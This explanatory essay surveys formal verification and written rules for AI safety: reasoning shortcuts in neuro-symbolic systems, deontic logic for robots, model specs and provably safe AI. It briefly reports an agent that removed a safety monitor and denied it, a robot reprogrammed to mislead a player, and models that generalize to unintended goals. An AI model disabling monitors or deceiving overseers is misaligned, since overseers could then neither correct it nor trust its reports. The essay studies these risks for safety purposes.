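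Smith asks whether a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm. It almost certainly wouldn't have, because designers who hadn't thought of the moon would also have left it out of the specification. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) discusses the same alarm and notes that some causes of computer failures are so subtle that people learned of them only from experience.

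A proof relates a program to a model but doesn't establish that the model describes the world accurately. The blogger egdaylight connects Smith's paper with a later column by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She adds that no complete discrete model of a complex physical system exists.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, accepts that theorems about the world are really theorems about mathematical models of it. He answers that people can test a model by checking its predictions. Nobody can show that Newton's laws are right, and they fail for electrons, but they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. This is a good defence of proofs about well-tested models. A camera's software would need a similar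 record of successful tests before anyone relied on it, and a record from one hospital might not apply to another with different doors and lighting.

### Networks that supply the symbols

Neuro-symbolic systems follow roughly the plan that Harnad sketched. In the type that researchers have studied most for grounding errors, a neural network called the concept extractor looks at an image and reports which concepts it contains. A fixed set of written rules then derives an answer from the concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car with a camera and one rule:

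Pedestrian OR RedLight ↔ Stop

People usually train such a system only on final answers, because marking every pedestrian and red light in thousands of images is expensive. Each training image is labeled with the right action, "stop" or "go", and the network has to learn from these labels alone what "pedestrian" and "red light" look like.

DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems, does this with probabilities. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the untrained network gives each concept a probability of 0.1. The car should go only if neither is present, so the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The right action is "stop", so training adjusts the network to raise that probability. Raising either "pedestrian" or "red light" to 0.9, with the other still at 0.1, increases it to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Training therefore doesn't favor the correct concept.

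A network could label pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, and still stop whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, where a system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols.

The error can come out when someone changes the rules. Suppose engineers put the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that in an emergency it may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians:

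| On the road | Network's report | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule with correct symbols | Emergency rule with swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance stops at a red light on an empty road and drives at a pedestrian, even though both rules are right and the rule engine applies them correctly.

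The swap would also undermine explanations and proofs, the two things that make written rules attractive for safety. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light that isn't there. And if engineers use the network's concept of a pedestrian to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, they will have proved only that it always stops for red lights.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people care only about the final answers and never reuse the concepts. They also say it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications, although researchers have found them in many benchmark tasks. Engineers today would probably start with a network already trained on captioned images to recognize pedestrians, which would make a complete swap much less likely. Smaller errors would remain, since faulty perception accounted for most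 of leading models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Counting the wrong meanings

The number of possible shortcuts depends on how many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rules, which turn a combination into an answer. The system answers every training image correctly if, for every g that occurs in training:

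β(α(g)) = β(g)

The intended network reports the truth, so α(g) = g. Any other α that satisfies the equation is a shortcut.

The car can meet four combinations of pedestrian and red light. Only the combination with neither leads to "go", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three lead to "stop", and the network can report each of them as any of the three without changing the answer. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments of meanings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the number of assignments by Mᴹ. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of assignments rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

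This calculation assumes that the training images include every combination and that every answer is correct, so collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't remove any of the shortcuts. If the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment, the rules determine a unique assignment only when each answer follows from exactly one combination of concepts, which is impossible for a car with two actions and four combinations.

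Restricting the network can rule out most shortcuts. In another of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a system looks at two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and has to determine whether they differ. The pairs 00 and 11 both give "no", while 01 and 10 both give "yes", so there are 2² × 2² = 16 assignments, 15 of them shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. If the task is to add the digits instead, that shortcut fails too, because 0 + 0 is 0 but 1 + 1 is 2.

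For networks restricted like this, a 2023 theorem gives a weaker condition. If repeating one item always gives a different answer from repeating another, as 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 do, then learning the right answers also leads to the right concepts. For pairs, the bound on misread digits shrinks with the square root of the share of wrong sums, so a hundredfold reduction in wrong sums lowers the bound only about tenfold.

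The training data also have to be varied enough. If the only sums in training were 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right.

### Looking for a second solution

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question of whether the rules fix the symbols' meanings as a constraint satisfaction problem. In such a problem, a program must give each unknown a value while meeting a set of conditions, as in a sudoku. The unknowns are the network's outputs, the values are the concepts they might stand for, and the conditions come from the rules. The program removes the intended solution and searches for another. If it finds none, the rules fix the meanings.

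In their first example, four outputs have to stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2, 3), but (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0) also work. There are eight solutions, so seven are shortcuts. If someone tells the program that the second output stands for 1, the third has to be 2, and only two solutions remain. Fixing the first output as 0 then leaves only the intended one.

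A quick check for shortcuts is to swap each pair of concepts and see whether the rules still hold. If they hold after even one swap, they allow shortcuts, but they may still allow them if every swap breaks the rules. Takemura and colleagues prove this with three outputs that follow one another in a circle, like the morning, afternoon and night shifts on a ward. Swapping any two shifts breaks the order. But if the network reads morning as afternoon, afternoon as night and night as morning, the order is still right even though every symbol is wrong.

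Checking whether the intended solution is the only one is coNP-complete, like the propositional reasoning described earlier. Finding the smallest set of facts that would remove all shortcuts is also hard. But a search limited to 10,000 solutions took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. When each concept had to be used exactly once, two tasks had no shortcuts. Two driving tasks, each with 21 outputs, had at least 10,000 shortcuts.

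A simple repair method, which fixes the meaning of one output at a time, removed every shortcut in six of the eight tasks. For one of the driving tasks, it had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to telling the system what every symbol means. No method that Takemura and colleagues tried worked on the other driving task. They used only a few artificial examples to represent the driving rules, so a full training set might rule out some of these shortcuts.

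This type of check would suit the hospital because engineers can run it before training. But it assumes that each output consistently picks out one kind of thing and that only the name might be wrong. An output that responds to green signs, some fire exits and a few vending machines doesn't match any solution of the puzzle.

### One labelled example per concept

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts, but labelling every image takes a lot of work. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (*Right for the Right Reasons*, 2025) found that one labelled image per concept could be enough. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The labelled image of a 4 supplies a reference point, or prototype, for the concept "4", and the network classifies any new image by its distance from the prototypes. Training on unlabelled images pushes the network to satisfy the rules while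 also taking account of which prototypes each image already resembles.

They tested this on two artificial tasks. In one, the system adds pairs of handwritten digits, but many pairs never occur in training. In the other, it looks for patterns among coloured shapes. They scored each concept by F1, which is high only if the network finds most instances of the concept and raises few false alarms. With DeepProbLog, the average F1 score rose from 4% to 96% on the digits and from 25% to 94% on the shapes.

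On the digits, Andolfi and Giunchiglia also compared prototypes with three older remedies. They used DeepProbLog and two other systems, Semantic Loss, which penalizes broken rules during training, and Logic Tensor Networks, which treat truth as a matter of degree:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Make the network reconstruct the image | 7% | 1% | 5% |
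| Reward it for using a variety of concepts | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Label every image of a 4 or a 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| All three of these together | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Prototypes, with one label per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Prototypes helped much less on real driving images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images for 21 concepts each, or 2,646 labels in all, but the concept score rose only from 8% to 16%. Scores varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain. The improvement was clearer in how often the network lumped different concepts together, a measure that fell from 82% to 35%. A concept score of 16% is still too low to support a proof about pedestrians.

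The method also depends on labelled examples of every concept. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none. The builders of a hospital robot might well forget a concept, just as they might forget a rule.

The theory behind the method assumes that the rules are correct, that each image determines its concepts, and that all images of one concept cluster around one point. Handwritten 4s look enough alike for the last assumption to be reasonable, but fire exits may not. If the one labelled photograph shows an exit with a green sign, the network may place glass exits without signs closer to its prototype for ordinary doors.

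Engineers can also remove shortcuts by training on more than one task. If the car learns the ordinary rule and the emergency rule together, the network has to report a red light with no pedestrian correctly, because that is the only case in which the car stops normally but goes in an emergency. The network can still confuse "pedestrian only" with "pedestrian and red light", since the car stops in both cases under either rule. This leaves 2² = 4 assignments instead of 27, and in all four the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one. The remaining confusion is harmless under these two rules, but the engineers had to think of the emergency rule before they trained the network.

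Another approach leaves shortcuts in place and tries to reveal them. Engineers can train several networks that all satisfy the rules and see where their concepts differ. If half of them call a pedestrian a red light, the combined system gives a 50% probability that there is a pedestrian, and an ambulance could stop whenever the system was that uncertain. Marconato and colleagues explain that this uncertainty shows which concepts a shortcut affects, so people also know which ones to label. This approach wouldn't help if all the networks learned the same shortcut.

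### A wrong meaning and a wrong goal

Reasoning shortcuts resemble goal misgeneralization. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin also did everything right in training, because both behaviours earned the same reward there. Both failures are dangerous because the system stays competent when circumstances change, as when the ambulance still drives well but heads towards the pedestrian.

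The causes differ, however. More varied training levels fixed the coin agent, but the car's ambiguity comes from its rule and remains even if the training images include every combination of pedestrians and red lights. A shortcut can also stay hidden when the surroundings change and appear only when someone edits the rules, so a hospital that improved its robot's rule book could introduce a failure without changing the network. Shortcuts that come from gaps in the training data, as with the two sums above, resemble the coin case much more closely.

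Written rules do give engineers two advantages. They can count the possible shortcuts before training, whereas nobody had a list of the other goals the coin agent might learn. They can also inspect the symbols between the camera and the rules, for example by testing the detector on a random sample of fire exits to estimate how often it misses one. They could report that rate alongside the theorem about door 7, but they would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the network or the hospital opened a new wing.

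## Can duties and values be written as rules?

A robot can recognize the hospital's fire exits by their radio tags, but nobody can tag a wrong action, so engineers who want a robot to behave ethically have to write its duties in terms a program can test. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, have looked to several sources for those duties.

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) draws its constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor is a separate program that checks an armed robot's lethal actions against these written constraints, each of which has a logical form. If it has to intervene, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the human operator that the action might break a constraint.

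In the mid-2000s the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson had a program learn a rule from ethicists' judgments. When a patient refuses treatment, a health worker can accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. The Andersons described each case by how strongly either choice would satisfy or violate three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Ethicists judged four cases, and the program used inductive logic programming to find a rule that fitted their answers. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. The rule also agreed with the ethicists on the other 14 of the 18 possible cases, which is a good result from four examples. But there are only 18 cases because somebody has already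 done much of the ethical work by scoring things like how autonomous the patient's decision is.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) considers vehicles that may have to decide whether to obey a rule. Suppose an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing and no available plan follows every rule. People have ranked its principles in advance, for example by putting protecting people above protecting property, and the aircraft chooses the plan that breaks the least important ones. A model checker, which examines every state the decision-making program can reach, can then prove that the program never picks a plan when a better one under the ranking is available. The proof doesn't cover what the aircraft perceives, so it could still land in a crowded field that it mistook for an empty one.

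### Two robots in intensive care

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot may act only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code. The code is written in deontic logic, which adds operators such as "ought" to ordinary logic. The people in charge choose the ethical theory on which the code is based.

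Their example has two robots working overnight in intensive care. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support whom doctors expect to recover. It could switch off the life support to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | R1 and the life support | R2 and the painkiller |
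|---|---|---|
| J | Ought to switch it off | No rule |
| O | No rule | Ought not to delay it |
| J⋆ | Ought to switch it off | Ought to delay it |
| O⋆ | Ought not to switch it off | Ought not to delay it |

People also rate the four possible outcomes. The best is that the life support stays on and the painkiller arrives on time, and the worst is the reverse of both. Bringsjord and colleagues then ask of each code whether it implies the best outcome. Only O⋆ does, and the proof is short:

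1. Code O⋆ is in force.
2. R1 therefore ought to leave the life support on, and R2 ought not to delay the painkiller.
3. The robots do what they ought to do.
4. The life support stays on and the painkiller arrives on time.
5. By the ratings, this is the best outcome.

Line 3 is the last of the hospital's six conditions, that the system acts only as the rules permit. It is an assumption, and almost all of the argument depends on it. Bringsjord and colleagues assume it only for "stringent" duties, those that a robot is obliged to be obliged to meet, and they rely on human overseers to help establish that the duties in the code are stringent.

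They conclude that neither robot can perform a misdeed under O⋆. The proof supports this for the two misdeeds in the example, but R2 could give ten times the right dose on time without breaking any rule in the table. The logic also doesn't restrict which code people choose. Under J⋆, the same five steps prove that R1 will kill its patient and R2 will leave the other patient in pain.

A real hospital's code would have to classify every relevant procedure, and the engine would also need facts about the building and the world. Bringsjord and colleagues expect this to take no more than four million formulas, which they think a computer could handle quickly enough. When the engine can't produce an answer, the robots must pause while people decide, and in intensive care that delay could hurt someone.

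### Duties that conflict

Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out conflicts of duty:

Ought(P) → NOT Ought(NOT P)

The axiom causes a problem when the delivery robot meets a bed in a narrow corridor and the only space to pull aside is in front of door 7, a fire exit. The robot ought to give way to the bed, which here means waiting at the fire exit, but it also ought not to wait at a fire exit. The axiom turns this conflict into a contradiction, from which the engine can derive that any action is permissible.

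Other programs handle conflicts without contradicting themselves and still do badly. In 2014 Alan Winfield and colleagues tested a robot that predicted the consequences of its possible actions and was supposed to keep people, played by other robots, from falling into a hole. It did well with one person in danger, but with two it spent so long changing which one to rescue that in 14 of 33 trials both fell in. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes work on verifying this kind of "consequence engine", so that its makers could be certain it selects the most ethical option it has found. That wouldn't necessarily have saved anyone in those 14 trials, because a robot could make the best choice at every instant but keep switching as the two people moved, and reach neither.

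Ranking the duties, as the emergency-landing example does, settles many conflicts. If the hospital ranks beds above fire exits, the robot pulls in at door 7. But a strict ranking ignores how much is at stake for each duty. A robot that always puts avoiding injury above keeping its schedule would have to stay on its charger, because every trip carries a small risk of bumping into someone. The engineers could use weights instead, but they would then have to debate what the weights should be.

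People also disagree about how some conflicts should be resolved. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that this makes it hard to decide what to verify, and they don't believe that collecting the values of the people affected is enough to guarantee a correct system. A model checker can show that an aircraft follows a ranking, but people still have to validate the ranking, and in these cases they disagree about it.

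### Duties that arise from a broken duty

People also fail to do what they should, and a robot that works with them needs to know what follows. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic can't describe this properly. Bringsjord and colleagues give a medical version. The first four lines are premises:

1. Ought(operate). Dr Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
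2. Ought(operate → tell). It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. NOT operate → Ought(NOT tell). If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. NOT operate. He doesn't operate.
5. Ought(operate) → Ought(tell). This follows from line 2 by an axiom that lets "ought" pass through an "if".
6. Ought(tell), from lines 1 and 5.
7. Ought(NOT tell), from lines 3 and 4.
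8. NOT Ought(NOT tell), from line 6 and the axiom against conflicts. This contradicts line 7.

The premises describe nothing stranger than a surgeon who neglects a patient, and Bringsjord and colleagues are willing to bet that it has happened.

The notation is an obvious possible cause of the contradiction, since "ought" is outside the "if" in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Rewriting either line to match the other removes the contradiction, but the rewritten rule no longer guides the surgeon. If line 2 becomes "operate → Ought(tell)", it is true simply because Jones doesn't operate, and "operate → Ought(NOT tell)" is true for the same reason. If line 3 becomes "Ought(NOT operate → NOT tell)", it follows from line 1 alone, and so does "Ought(NOT operate → tell)".

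Later logics make every duty relative to circumstances. People rank the possible situations, and what Jones ought to do in given circumstances is whatever he does in the best situation that fits them. In the best situation overall, he operates and tells the patient, but in the best one without an operation, he doesn't tell the patient. The duties to tell and not to tell no longer conflict, because they apply to different circumstances. This approach requires somebody to rank the bad situations as well as the good ones.

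Although this problem is called a paradox, it has practical consequences for safety. When a bandage jams the delivery robot's axle at door 7, the robot has already broken the fire-exit rule, and safety then depends on whether it calls a porter. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method made no provision for situations in which someone has already violated a duty, but they were working on logics that could handle them.

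### Is a bicycle a vehicle?

So far the words in the rules have had clear meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that many words in rules don't. A law that bans vehicles from a park plainly bans cars, but it's unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this open texture. A word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of unsettled ones, where whoever applies the rule has to choose whether the word fits. He didn't think better drafting could remove the fringe, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what the rule should do in an unforeseen case until it arises.

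Even a core case can be hard to decide. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, asked about a working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whether the ban should apply to it depends on what the ban is for.

The British Nationality Act of 1981 provided a fair test of how far logic can get with a real law. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a translation of a large part of it into a logic program. The Act suits this treatment, since it consists mostly of definitions that build on one another. Its first rule becomes roughly:

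BritishCitizen(x) IF BornInUK(x) AND BornAfterCommencement(x) AND at x's birth, a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK

With enough rules of this kind, the program can work out whether someone is a citizen and show the sections of the Act that support the answer. One provision needed a default rule because the Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". New evidence about the parents can therefore overturn the program's conclusion.

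The translation kept the law's vague words. Whether a parent was "settled" depends partly on whether the parent was "ordinarily resident", a phrase whose meaning British judges had to decide in a dispute over student grants in the early 1980s. People who apply for naturalization must be "of good character". A program can prompt its user to say whether an applicant has a good character, and then reason correctly from the reply. This is a sensible division of labour, and it guarantees officials a correct conclusion if their answers are right and the translation is faithful. However, it requires an official to supply the answers, and a robot working alone has no official to ask.

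The same difficulty appears in the formula that Bringsjord and colleagues sketch for part of Asimov's first law. In words, if something would be injurious to a human, a robot ought to see to it that it doesn't happen. The logic is fine, but "injurious" is hard to define, because a surgeon's incision injures a patient, and so might a truthful diagnosis. Engineers could train a neural network to classify injuries, and today's language models would agree with most people about most cases. But the proof would then depend on a learned classifier, which has the same risks as other learned symbols.

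### A robot that obeys and still does harm

In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argues more generally that machine ethics can't guarantee good outcomes. Philosophers haven't agreed on an ethical theory, and each candidate conflicts with some judgment that people are unwilling to give up. Even with the right theory, a machine could choose badly because its knowledge and computing power are limited and the world is complicated. Brundage adds that a complete technical solution still wouldn't ensure good results for society, since other people decide who builds such machines and how to use them.

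Brundage accepts that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations. His argument is strong against proving that a machine will behave ethically in general, but much weaker against a program that stops a robot from doing a few specific things.

An experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield supports Brundage's point about society. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a robot watched someone, again played by a robot, try to guess which of two options was right. The watching robot knew the answer, predicted the result of each guess and stepped in to help. The experimenters then changed how it valued the results. With one change it competed with the player for the prize, and with another it misled the player into losing. Neither change required new abilities, because a machine that can predict which actions would help a person can also predict which would harm them.

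Lenat had to put part of EURISKO's code where the program couldn't change it. Engineers can similarly prove that a robot's software never alters its own values, but they can't prove that its owner won't alter them. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that preventing misuse requires laws and oversight, which seems right, though the same is true of most tools. If the values are readable, an inspector can at least see what somebody has changed.

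### A formula for following distance

Defenders of written duties can reply that most machines don't need a theory of ethics. A car needs to know how to drive carefully, and part of that fits in a formula. In 2017 three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules meant to capture a careful driver's duties. One duty is not to hit the car in front. The minimum gap is:

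d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case the rules allow, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind keeps accelerating at a until it responds, and then brakes at only b, the minimum the rules require. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. If the gap is at least the difference, the cars don't touch. A negative result means that no gap is needed.

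Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

This theorem covers a real duty, and its assumptions are explicit. It assumes that the car measures speeds and distances correctly, that its brakes deliver b, and that the car in front never slows faster than B. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the gap would have to be about 65 metres. In practice, the car behind could brake harder than the rule requires. At 8 instead of 4, without accelerating first, it would stop in 35 metres. Engineers could cover the fallen tree by making B very large, but this would lengthen the required gaps, and other drivers would keep moving into them.

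The researchers claim that a car which follows the rules won't cause an accident, and that if everyone followed them there would be none. They don't promise that the car will never be in a crash, since a car waiting in traffic can't stop someone from driving into the back of it. The rules also require drivers to be careful where they can't see far, so the car has to assume how fast a hidden pedestrian might step out. The word "reasonable" still has an open texture, but people have replaced it in the rules with numbers such as B, and a regulator who thinks a number is wrong can change it for every car at once.

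### Firm rules and judgment in language models

Language models, by contrast, receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and very few fit a formula. The companies that build these models write their principles in ordinary prose and train the models on them. Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution is a formal specification.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command determines whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, explains that a small set of hard rules binds everyone. Most of these are prohibitions, so no user can get help with making a bomb. The Spec's other rules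 are defaults. A user can ask the model to be rude for fun, but the model should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new texts and finds this hierarchy basically unchanged, although OpenAI has moved one principle, on controlling side effects, down to a level that users can override.

For cases that the instructions don't cover, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgment that stays faithful to human intent and oversight. The passages Mowshowitz quotes warn against taking instructions only literally, which is of little use where users didn't think ahead, and against privately deciding what users "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. The model should raise what a user may have overlooked and let the user choose. It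 also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task, which is an attempt to forbid loophole-hunting in general instead of closing loopholes one at a time. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for its model Claude to weigh, with a short list of "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom employers trust to work without a rigid checklist, and it gives reasons even for the constraints, in the hope that Claude will agree with them. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), the constitution's main author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, says that the aim is good judgment in difficult cases, and that models need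 to be very responsive to human oversight for now. Anthropic writes primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes primarily for people.

Writing rules in prose avoids some of the problems with writing them in logic. A language model can usually tell that a ban on vehicles wasn't meant to cover a memorial truck, and a conflict between two values doesn't let it derive every possible conclusion. But nobody can prove a theorem about how the model will behave. One of the reasons OpenAI gives for its models departing from the Spec is that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Goal misgeneralization happens this way, so writing a goal down doesn't prevent it if a network still has to learn the goal from training. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the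 October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

The better argument for publishing such principles is that outsiders can dispute them. OpenAI points out that a public text lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and it has changed the Spec in response to criticism. It also argues that more intelligence won't settle which trade-offs are right, so people need something written to argue about. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says the constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency and accountability, even though much of it consists of broad principles. But he thinks the transparency could have gone further. Readers can judge a published principle, but they need tests to tell how reliably a model follows it. OpenAI released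 a set of test scenarios alongside its March explanation.

Some firm rules could have stronger protection than training provides. A separate program, like Arkin's governor, could block any payment an AI agent tries to make above a fixed sum, and engineers could prove that it always does. This works because every payment is clearly either above the sum or not. A rule against helping someone make a bomb has many borderline cases, so a program that enforced it would itself have to learn from examples.

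## Can advanced AI be verified against a written model of the world?

A program that caps an AI agent's payments only has to look at each payment. Most harm depends on what happens after the AI acts, so a program that prevents it also needs to know something about the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing that knowledge down outside the AI. Their design adds three parts to an AI system:

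- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This is the theorem that Stuart Russell and colleagues described in 2016, with the world model as φ and the specification as ψ. Russell and one of those colleagues, Max Tegmark, also worked on the new proposal.

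The proposal is much less ambitious than Cyc. The AI can be a neural network that no one understands, so nobody has to write down common sense for it to think with. The written knowledge only has to be good enough for checking what the network does. If a hospital used a network to plan its robot's deliveries, for example, the hospital would only have to write down what bears on collisions and blocked exits.

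### A model that can be vague but not wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. The model can be vague about these effects as long as it isn't wrong, as their co-author Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Ammann calls a model a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more.

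Suppose the specification requires the hospital robot to be standing still whenever it touches a person. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. Nobody can predict where a patient will walk, so the model only sets a maximum speed for people of 2 metres per second in any direction. In half a second, a person can cover 1 metre and the robot at most half a metre. The robot therefore meets the specification if it starts braking whenever anyone is 1.5 metres away, whatever that person does next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people like this because they doubt that a detailed model of human behaviour could be both readable and accurate.

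The limits are hard to choose. A child on a scooter can go faster than 2 metres per second. If the engineers raise the limit to 13 metres per second, faster than anyone has ever run, the robot has to brake whenever anyone is within 7 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, the system will meet it with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in any second. The probability of staying safe would be at least 99.4% for a ten-minute delivery, but the guaranteed minimum would fall to 42% for a whole day. Somebody has to supply ε, and a realistic value has to include causes of error that nobody has thought of.

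Engineers already write world models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be impossible for an AI that deals directly with something as complex as the world economy or an ecosystem. Machine learning would then have to produce the model. They rank the options by how much safety each would give:

- At the bottom, the assumptions about the world stay hidden in the AI's training data.
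- A trained simulator that nobody can read is slightly better.
- A model that experts have fully audited is better still, and one that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics is better than that.
- At the top, the system needs no world model, because it would be safe in any possible world.

### The only path to controllable AI?

In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They argue that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. Omohundro adds that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has flaws, and that powerful AI is likely to find and exploit them all. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as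 companies can't sell a drug without such bounds.

A proof shows only what is impossible within its model. For example, a theorem might show that nobody can log in to a computer without the password. An AI could still get in by persuading an employee to reveal it, and the theorem would remain true.

Tegmark also hopes to turn what networks learn into ordinary code that people can verify. In one demonstration, a network learned to add numbers and an automated method extracted a Python program from it. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those used in training. This approach would let people prove that a learned ability works correctly, but probably only for some abilities. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *The Singapore Consensus* that a physicist could typically program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method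 she uses to recognize her mother. Recognizing a fire exit is more like the second task, so it would probably also be hard to turn into code that people can verify.

### Landing on Mars

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares these hopes with what engineers can prove today. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its makers had verified that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He expects proofs about AI in the physical world to cover only rough approximations of that world, over short periods.

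Ammann accepts that the proofs are about models, and relies on overapproximation to connect them to the world. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but representing it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation, so the robot is better evidence that rough models are useful than that they can support a guarantee.

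Rough models can still make things much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson would call the engineers' figures estimates rather than guarantees. Ammann thinks a guarantee can be probabilistic, because one can prove that the probability of a failure is at most 1%. But such a proof takes its probabilities from the world model, so it is only as good as the measurements behind them. Dickson also points out that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is much less reassuring than no chance.

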